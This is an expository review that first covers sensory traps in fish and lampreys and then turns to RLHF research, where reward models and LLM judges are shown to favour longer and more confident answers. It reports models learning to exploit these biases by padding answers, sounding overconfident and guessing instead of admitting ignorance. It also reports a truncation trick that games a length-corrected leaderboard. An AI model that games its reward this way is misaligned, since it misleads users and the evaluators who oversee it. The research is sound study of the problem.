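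Saldívar Lemus (2010) studied the same question more closely in an earlier thesis, *Coevolución antagonista*, which Macías Garcia supervised. Each trial placed one pregnant female, from one of the same six species, in a tank stocked with live insect larvae. The next tank held two males with highly conspicuous bands, from either *A. splendens* or *C. pardalis*. Each trial lasted a week, with 15 minutes of observation a day.

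| Species | Band score of its males | Minutes a day attending to males | Minutes a day seeking food | Body weight lost in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X. eiseni* | 0.39 | 2.96 | 0.13 | 9.8% |
| *C. audax* | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.04% |
| *X. captivus* | 1.84 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 8.3% |
| *X. variata* | 3.57 | 1.35 | 0.12 | between 3.7% and 8.3% |
| *C. pardalis* | 5.68 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 3.7% |
| *A. splendens* | 7.96 | 1.85 | 0.64 | 9.3% |

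Females of *X. eiseni*, whose own males have no band, did worst. They spent a fifth of their time on the neighbouring males and less than 1% looking for food, and ate about half a larva a day. Females of *C. pardalis*, whose own males have a bold band, ate more than two larvae a day with the same kind of males in view. They had evidently kept their response to larvae, which supports discrimination over a simple rise in threshold.

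To check whether any pair of active fish nearby would have distracted *X. eiseni* females, Saldívar Lemus repeated the test with males of *X. captivus*, whose band is almost invisible. The time the females spent on the males fell from 19.7% to 2.4%, and their foraging rose from 0.8% to 10.9%. They lost about half as much weight as before, 4.5% according to the thesis's text and 5.5% according to its tables.

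The number of larvae they ate hardly changed, however, at 0.65 a day against 0.58. Saldívar Lemus attributes most of the weight difference to swimming. Females who chased banded males kept changing speed and direction, which uses far more energy than steady swimming, and pregnant females are already heavier. If that is right, the trap harms these females more through wasted effort than through missed meals. The control is imperfect because it used males of a different species, which may differ in more than their tails. Painting bands on the *X. captivus* males, as in the 2005 study, would have been a cleaner test.

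The comparison across species is weaker still. Saldívar Lemus argues that females lose less weight in species whose males have more elaborate bands, because selection has had more opportunity to help them. Four of the six species fall exactly in the predicted order. The thesis gives this correlation a p-value below 0.001, but four species would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. The other two species contradict the prediction. *C. audax* females lost almost no weight, although their males have no band, and *A. splendens* females lost nearly the most, although their males have the boldest band. With all six species included, the rank correlation is about −0.09, which is close to zero.

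Saldívar Lemus gives reasons for leaving out *C. audax* and *A. splendens*. *C. audax* seemed to hunt by movement more than by colour, so it noticed larvae whenever they moved. *A. splendens* eats mainly plants, so larvae were the wrong food for it. She suggests that the change to a plant diet could be another way out of the trap, since a fish that eats plants loses little by mistaking a tail for a larva. When she added waterweed to the tank, *A. splendens* lost 6.0% of its weight instead of 9.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both explanations are reasonable, but she arrived at them after seeing the results. The better-supported finding, from *X. eiseni*, is that a conspicuous band can badly distract females in a species that has not adapted to it.

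### From trap to honest signal

Females of the banded species have mostly stopped treating the band as food, yet they still prefer males who have it. Macías Garcia and Ramirez propose that females now use the band to judge males, and that it has become an honest signal, one whose strength reflects something about the sender that the receiver benefits from knowing. Signals usually stay honest because they are hard to produce and maintain, and males in poor condition can't manage a good one.

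Their fourth experiment tested whether the band harms males. They photographed the tails of 11 male and 11 female *A. splendens* from outdoor ponds and measured how much tissue was missing. Females have no band, so the biologists measured the matching strip of tail, which a broken black stripe marks off in both sexes. Males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres, about 12% of the band, and females 1.6 square millimetres, about 4% of the strip. The damage to males was largely confined to the band, as one would expect if other fish were biting it.

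Regrowing a badly damaged tail also takes energy. The biologists clipped the tail fins of 12 males, kept them under the same conditions and weighed them every week for two months. Males that regrew more tissue lost more weight. Regrowth explained about a third of the variation in weight loss, and the relation only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The clipping removed an average of 23% of the whole fin, whereas males in the ponds had lost 12% of the band alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much energy males use to repair ordinary wear.

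To establish that the bands are honest signals as well as costly ones, someone would have to show that males in better condition carry better or less damaged bands, and that females gain by choosing them. Macías Garcia and Ramirez did not measure indirect benefits to females, such as healthier offspring. They suggest that the yellow pigment may be another cost, because fish may also need that kind of pigment for other purposes, but they did not test this.

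Biting makes the band a handicap only while some fish still mistake it for food, and selection is reducing that mistake. If every fish learned or evolved to leave tails alone, the band would have to handicap males in some other way to stay informative. *A. splendens* may not have reached that point, given the damage to its males' tails.

### A trap without a price

Female sea lampreys came to use a deceptive signal reliably without giving up the older response. According to Fissette and colleagues, spawning females tell larvae from males by PZS, the compound in larval odour that cancels the attraction of 3kPZS. But migrating females swim towards 3kPZS even when it comes with ten times as much PZS.

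Females probably discriminate only when spawning because a mistake does them more harm then. A spawning female has a few days, or at most a week, to find a mate before she dies, and she has limited energy left. Following the smell of larvae wastes both. A migrating female can't spawn yet, so a male gains no mating by attracting her, and her response takes her upstream without leading her to his nest. The smell of males also tends to come from streams with good spawning grounds, where she needs to go. *Female sea lamprey shift orientation toward a conspecific chemical cue* (Brant, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) states the general condition that selection favours females who adjust their responses if responding the same way in both settings lowers their fitness.

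Fissette and colleagues suspect that migrating females preferred the complete natural odour of larvae because it contains other attractive compounds. The male's signal would then be an incomplete copy, and even less likely to mislead females. But they tested only PZS as a way to tell the two sources of 3kPZS apart. Migrating females might use some other molecule, in which case their older response has changed after all.

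"Reliable" is also a weaker claim here than "honest" is for the fish. A spawning female who follows 3kPZS where there is little PZS will find a mature male, which is useful to her, but the experiments do not show that a stronger smell indicates a better male. The fish's yellow band is supposed to indicate which males are better, though the evidence for this is still incomplete.

Biologists therefore can't assume that a receiver will resist a signal just because it exploits her. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* cites inconsistent findings on whether sexual selection later changes such preferences. Some exploited receivers even benefit. The structures that male fiddler crabs build give females cover from predators whether or not they mate with the builder. A hungry fish gets no such benefit from a false larva. Fissette and colleagues note that most research on these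 biases has dealt with signals that imitate food or predators. Mistaken responses are most likely to be harmful in those cases, so harmful exploitation, and the resistance that follows from it, may be less common than the best-known examples suggest.

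## Longer answers

Length is a convenient first case from language models because it is easy to measure and because researchers recorded evaluators' preference for longer text before they trained models to satisfy it. It also raises the same problem as the túngara frog experiments, where adding chucks to a call also added energy. A longer answer usually contains more information, so an evaluator who picks it may be biased or may be right.

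### The preference before the training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, an early use of RLHF. They expected length to influence the ratings, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens. (A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.)

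They also counted how often their labellers, the people they paid to compare summaries, chose the longer of two summaries by the same model. Two of these models had learned only from example summaries, not yet from preferences. Labellers chose the longer summary 54% of the time for the smaller one and 57% for the larger. For a model that summarised news articles, where the narrow limit on length did not apply, the figure was 62%.

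Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made the same count in three collections of preferences that developers use for training. In WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange, the answer with more upvotes was longer 59.6% of the time. In the third set, RLCD, the figure was 63.1%, but this is little evidence of people's tastes because a language model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt designed to produce a good reply and one from a prompt designed to produce a bad one, and the first was automatically labelled as preferred.

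Stack Exchange gives the clearest evidence that the preference for longer answers came before model training, because people wrote the answers for other people and no model was being trained on the votes. But longer answers to programming questions may well be more thorough, and upvotes don't show whether voters preferred the thoroughness or the length.

### What training did with it

These preferences are mild, but they had a large effect on trained models. Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF on each of the three datasets. They then sorted its answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. The reward would rise within the bins if the model had learned to write better answers of the same length, but would barely change if it had only learned to write more, because its answers would simply move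 into the longer, higher-scoring bins.

| Dataset | How often the longer answer was preferred | Correlation between length and reward | Average tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is probably too low. After training, few answers were as short as the old ones, so there was little to compare within each length bin. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty for drifting from the original model, the lengths stayed closer together and the share rose to 15%. The share for Stack Exchange is high because the original answers were already near the maximum length and could not grow much.

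Oddly, the reward model trained on WebGPT relied on length the most, although WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers the least. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' scores for each pair of answers during training. For most pairs the two scores stayed close, so the models had learned little from them. In most of the pairs that the models separated confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher. WebGPT was also the hardest dataset. Its reward model matched the recorded choice only 61.5% of the time, against 70% for Stack Exchange and 80% for RLCD. Reward models seem to rely on length when they can't learn anything subtler.

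Stiennon and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this. They asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labellers compare the two versions. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. The reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. People preferred these edited versions 76% of the time, but the model scored them higher than the originals only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

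Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and rewarded the language model only for coming close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models imitating human annotators compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The model trained on length alone won 56%, 59% and 64% of these comparisons. The model trained with ordinary RLHF, using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences, won 58%, 58% and 63%.

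Singhal and colleagues tested whether the simulated annotators simply favored long answers by drawing eight answers from the original model for each question and keeping the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD these were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, so training for length had changed something besides length. The researchers suspect the drift penalty was responsible, because repetitive filler would have moved the model far from its original behavior, while more descriptive writing could reach the target length with a smaller penalty. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%, although the answers were much longer.

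### When people prefer the shorter answer

Those experiments used small models and datasets that developers have since largely replaced. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested newer reward models and compared them directly with people. The researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and then shortened the longer version again. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any quirks of rewriting would affect both answers. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

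On average, four openly available reward models gave the longer answer the higher score 60.1% of the time, whereas people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The people often disagreed with one another, and the published agreement rate implies that all three people judging a pair chose the same answer in only about one pair in six.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. Length was one of the two features on which these judges differed most from people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

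People may have wanted information in both 2020 and 2025, but the tasks were very different. A summary of 30 tokens has to leave things out, and ten more tokens can restore something important. A chatbot's answer is usually long already, and the rewrites were supposed to add nothing. Since the tasks differed and nobody followed the same raters over time, the results don't establish that people have grown wary of long answers, the way some of the Mexican fish stopped biting at yellow bands.

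If so, raters preferred longer answers because they usually had more content, and the reward models learned to favor length even when the content was missing. Padding would then be a sensory trap, like the fish's yellow band.

### Taking length out of the score

Developers who know that a judge favours longer answers can try to correct the scores for it. The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model answers 805 instructions and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate, the average chance that the judge prefers its answer. The designers originally didn't correct for length because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data the designers studied. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference far more than they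 could have exploited people's.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's past choices:

chance that the judge prefers the model = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + L + I)))

M stands for how good the model is compared with the baseline. L depends on how much longer the model's answer is, and I depends on how difficult the instruction is. The curve is the one the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a gap between two scores into a probability. After fitting all three terms, Dubois and colleagues set L to zero and recalculated the win rate.

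Suppose two models are equally good, so that M and I are both zero, but one writes answers two standard deviations longer than the other's. Suppose also that each standard deviation adds 0.25 to L. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

chance that the judge prefers the longer answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25 × 2)) = 62%

The wordier model looks clearly better. With L set to zero, the chance returns to 50%, as it should for two equally good models.

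AlpacaEval's actual formula limits the benefit of length. It passes the difference in length through the tanh function, which levels off at 1, so a difference of two standard deviations counts as 0.96. With the same coefficient, the uncorrected win rate would be 56% instead of 62%. The designers assumed that each further increase in length matters less, as Akre and her colleagues found for chucks. Stiennon and colleagues had used a similar regression in 2020, but with the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths, so every doubling counts equally.

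Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, but this may be because they left out something useful.

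The leaderboard rankings changed too. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were among the shortest of any model near the top, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model tuned on preferences wrote more than twice as much and fell eight places. Open models that had gone through RLHF generally fell the most. Dubois and colleagues note that this is what one would expect if those models' developers had been exploiting the judge's bias, intentionally or not.

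The corrected ranking also agreed better with the votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favour long answers, but probably less strongly than GPT-4 Turbo did, because otherwise removing the effect of length should have made the two rankings agree less.

A correction for length can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, sparing only some that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and adjusted for it, which raised the score to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered the score to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for answers longer and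 shorter than the baseline's, was far more vulnerable, and the same truncation raised its score by 40.8 percentage points.

### Information or padding

The regression doesn't separate padding from content, so if a model's longer answers win because they cover more, that advantage becomes part of L and the correction removes it along with the bias. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one wants to compare models as if they wrote equally long answers. A user who wants a full explanation may not want that comparison.

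Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make the strongest case that judges mostly reward information. They divide the quality of an answer, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer's words are to predict from the question. A new fact adds much more information mass than a repeated sentence, which adds almost none.

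Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questions in different ways and then judge the results against its ordinary answers. When they pasted the same answer three times in a row, it lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail lost heavily when they contained about as much information as the ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The researchers conclude that length affects the win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information.

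Their experiments show that GPT-4's preference for longer answers depended on what the extra text contained. They are less convincing about which content it rewarded, because conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and a false or useless detail can be as unpredictable as a true and useful one. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a related tendency among model judges to favour specific details, such as figures and cited authorities, whether or not they are correct. An answer could therefore gain information mass and win more often without becoming more informative.

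The padding was also crude. Most readers would notice an answer pasted three times, but a fluent rewrite that makes the same point in twice as many words is harder to catch. Even crude repetition sometimes works on a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that were just the post's title, written once or twice. The larger model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

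The rewriting experiments have a weakness too, because lengthening an answer can also change its content and style. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate a lengthened answer with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that the exercise might be jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, and that it reduces cortisol, a stress hormone, but the prose is much heavier. People who rejected such answers may have disliked the prose rather than the length, and reward models that accepted them may have been responding to the added detail.

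The *Survey* identifies a general problem in isolating the effect of length. Researchers who rewrite an answer to make it longer may also change its style or fluency. If they instead compare answers that a model wrote independently, the longer ones may really be better.

Hu and colleagues developed a test called AdapAlpaca that partly controls for answer length. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same baseline answers, while AdapAlpaca chooses a baseline answer about as long as the one being tested. They used both tests on TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization. The models won more often on both tests after this training, but the gain was smaller when the lengths matched, so length had exaggerated a real improvement.

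Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that length accounted for about a third of the advantage that their larger model gained from human feedback over ordinary supervised training. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time before the correction for length and about 65% after it. In a comparison on news articles, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 out of 7 and the published summary 5.54. The three sentences were 50% longer than the summary. A regression predicted that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, so about four fifths of their lead was associated with their greater length.

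Length therefore accounts for between a third and nearly all of an apparent improvement, depending on the task and on how short the original answers were. A preference for longer answers is mostly sound when answers leave out things that readers need, but it mostly rewards padding when they are already complete. None of these measures includes the time spent reading the extra words, so even a preference for more information can go too far.

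### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can discourage long answers through the preference data, the reward model or the training of the language model. Singhal and colleagues tried all three. The table gives the average length of the resulting answers in tokens and how often the simulated annotators preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
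| None (ordinary RLHF) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| No preference training at all | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Stronger penalty for drift | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Penalty on length | training failed | training failed | 72, 44% |
| No training on very long answers | 127, 48% | training failed | training failed |
| Data balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
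| Extra pairs with mismatched answers | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only pairs the reward model found hard | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

Win rates of 48% or 49% do not differ significantly from 50%. On WebGPT, three of the remedies therefore cut the length by 40% or more without clearly making the answers worse. No remedy worked on all three datasets, and most made the answers significantly worse on at least one.

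A direct penalty on length is the most obvious idea, and it failed outright in two of three cases. The penalty is indiscriminate, like a higher response threshold in the fish, and falls as heavily on an answer that needs its length as on one that doesn't.

Balancing the data means discarding pairs until longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange this produced the best result in the table, with answers shorter than those of the original model and preferred to those of ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT the resulting reward model matched the recorded choice only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Some of the drop in accuracy presumably came from no longer being able to use length as a shortcut, since always picking the longer answer would have scored 55.7%. On RLCD the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data no longer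 favoured longer answers.

A gentler method was to add mismatched pairs. The researchers paired a real answer to a question with an answer to an unrelated question, and labelled the real one as better, to teach the reward model to check whether an answer fits its question. The correlation with length fell by between a third and a half, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But the language models trained this way still wrote longer answers than before training, and on RLCD the annotators liked those answers less than the ones from ordinary RLHF.

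Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted padding more directly. They had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer in existing pairs, then trained the reward models further on 1,000 of the new pairs, in which the wordier answer was always the rejected one. The reward models then favoured longer answers about 45% of the time, down from 60.1% but still above the 33.7% for people. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. This is closer to teaching a fish to tell a larva from a tail, but the lengthened answer was already the worse of the two, so a reward model could often get the pair right without learning anything about length.

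The benefit is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the drop to 45% runs from 0.7 to 29.7 percentage points. Disagreement with people's choices on the length pairs fell by only 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the retrained reward models may not have matched people any better. They chose the longer answer less often, but not necessarily when people would have rejected it.

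According to Dubois and colleagues, Lichang Chen and others have tried to separate an answer's length from its quality inside the reward model by training the model to predict both. This method can't be used for a test such as AlpacaEval, because its judge is a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain.

It is hard to establish how much any of these remedies reduces quality, because the usual measure of quality is another evaluator that prefers longer answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated annotators may have had this preference. If they did, some of the losses in the table reflect the answers' shorter length rather than lower quality.

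## Confident answers

An answer can also get a higher rating by sounding confident. Evaluators have to check the facts to find out whether the confidence is justified, and checking takes time. A confident mistake may therefore score as well as a correct answer, and better than an honest "I don't know".

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. To test a language model in the same way, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. The numbers in this table are invented.

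| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 100% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20 points |

This model is well calibrated when it claims 60% and overconfident when it claims more. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to groups with more answers:

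(20 × 0 + 30 × 10 + 50 × 20) / 100 = 13 points

A low calibration error doesn't make a model's confidence useful. The model in the table is right 73% of the time overall. If it wrote "73% sure" after every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They often use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

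"Confidence" can mean three things in a language model. Its internal probability is how much probability it assigns to its chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Researchers can often measure this, but readers don't see it. Its stated confidence is what it writes about its own certainty, such as "90% sure" or "I'm not certain". Its tone is how assertive the wording is, whether or not the answer mentions certainty.

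A model's internal probabilities often start out well calibrated. In its first stage of training, the model is penalized for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gave a whole class of answers too much probability, scaling that class down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Their proof covers only a weak form of calibration. Preference training has a different goal and lacks this correction. Measurements that OpenAI published in 2023 show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

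### How raters respond to tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes people miss mistakes. They had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in all. They told the models to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, or to use simpler or more complex language, and didn't show these instructions to the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each output, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves.

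| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, although the researchers found the most errors there. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned only 60 pence for each pair of outputs. The assertive tone may have led some of them to think they didn't need to check.

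The researchers' own figures are less certain. Their percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, too, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the crowdworkers' figures would be accurate only if assertive outputs contained fewer errors than cautious ones, and the researchers found no sign of that in their check.

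Outputs that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each output was, and people may call an answer persuasive because it is good. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 outputs, is stronger evidence. Refusing to answer lowered an output's quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. A model that lacks the facts would therefore score higher by making something up than by declining to answer.

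Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar preference in four datasets used to train a reward model. They found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and texts with these phrases also lost to plain ones. Raters seem to have penalised doubt without rewarding extra certainty.

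This fits the results on tone if a plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with words such as "I'm certain it's", and did the same for a bare "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

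The raters' dislike of hedging has some basis. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, using 49 different prompts. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. In the terms used for animal signals, hedging is informative about quality, so a rater who can't check the answers does better to pick the confident one. This preference becomes a problem when training rewards the model for leaving out the hedge.

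### What training does with the preference

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and the later ones did the reverse.

They then gave the reward model trained on the four datasets a question about a capital city, followed by an opening phrase but no answer, so that only the wording could affect the score. Plain openings averaged 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between certain and doubtful openings implies that an evaluator would prefer the certain one 94% of the time. In the datasets, hedged texts won only 8% less often than certain ones, a much weaker preference. The reward model may have exaggerated this preference, but the gap may also be large because the model doesn't normally score openings without answers.

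Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the rewards that reward models give complete answers. They made two copies of the same answer, added a random confidence score between 0 and 3 to one and between 7 and 10 to the other, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the answer had lost in the original data. When the better of two answers had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than without the scores. Preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models had probably extended a preference learned from other wording.

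Models trained with RLHF or direct preference optimization also stated higher confidence than their earlier versions, whose confidence scores were more spread out. Leng and colleagues' results show mixed effects of ordinary RLHF on calibration, although they write that it makes calibration worse. Of the two models they trained, Llama3-8B had lower calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons, while the changes for Mistral-7B were mostly small and went in both directions.

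Calibration error can fall while confidence rises because training also makes models more accurate. When Llama3-8B reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, training raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 44 to 26 points. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which here comes to 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Llama3-8B's stated confidence was no more useful after training for spotting the mistakes that remained.

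Both of these models are small. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that larger models, such as GPT-4o, are better calibrated but still systematically overconfident when they answer without a list of options. Developers have since replaced the models in all of these experiments, so the figures show what preference training can do but are weak evidence of how well current models are calibrated.

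### Scoring that rewards guessing

Tests of language models, like human raters, create pressure towards confident answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect p points for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing is the better choice however small p is.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why false statements survive the later stages of training. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer with some made-up content. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

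They illustrate the result with a question about Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give the date only if it knew it. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The errors start in the first stage of training, before the scoring has any effect. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will make some false statements after this stage even if everything it read was true. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least about the share of facts that appeared only once in the training text. The argument about scoring applies to later training, when a developer could teach the model to admit ignorance but has little incentive to do so.

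The same arithmetic applies when developers reward a model only for answers that a computer has confirmed as correct. An assertive tone doesn't affect this check, but the scoring still favours guessing if a wrong answer and no answer both score zero. It is uncertain how much of the guessing in real models comes from this, because Kalai and colleagues offer a proof about the best strategy and a survey of tests, but did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how often the models guessed.

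### What readers believe

A model's internal probability may distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well even when none of that information reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information failed to reach readers. In their experiments, 301 people read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

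| Model | AUC of its internal probability | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The size of that overestimate may not carry over to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions across the whole range of the models' internal confidence. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% of them right, and a reader used to a more reliable assistant would expect better.

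In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers trusted explanations that said "I am sure" more than those that said "I am somewhat sure", and trusted those that said "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. Some answers gave only a statement of confidence, in about nine words.

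The extra text did not help readers judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence moderately favoured no real difference. Length can raise a reader's confidence even when the wording about certainty stays the same. An evaluator who seems to prefer longer answers may be responding partly to how convincing they are.

### Useful confidence and needless doubt

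Training a model to hedge everything would not solve the problem. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. If a model hedges right and wrong answers alike, its hedges also don't help readers tell them apart, just as "73% sure" after every answer wouldn't.

Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake in a game. Players saw a trivia question and an answer from an imaginary AI called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer won a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Each version of the game had 25 players and 50 rounds, with feedback after every choice.

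When Marvin sounded certain whenever he was right and doubtful whenever he was wrong, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, he gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Players' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and rose only to 86% afterwards, although Marvin made no more such mistakes. In the underconfident version, he hedged five right answers instead. Accuracy was 66% at first but then rose to 98%.

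Needless hedging hurt players more in the short run, but overconfidence affected them for longer. Players given the overconfident Marvin became slightly more willing to rely on his hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small. The researchers had also excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may do worse. Real models never hedge as accurately as Marvin did in the calibrated game.

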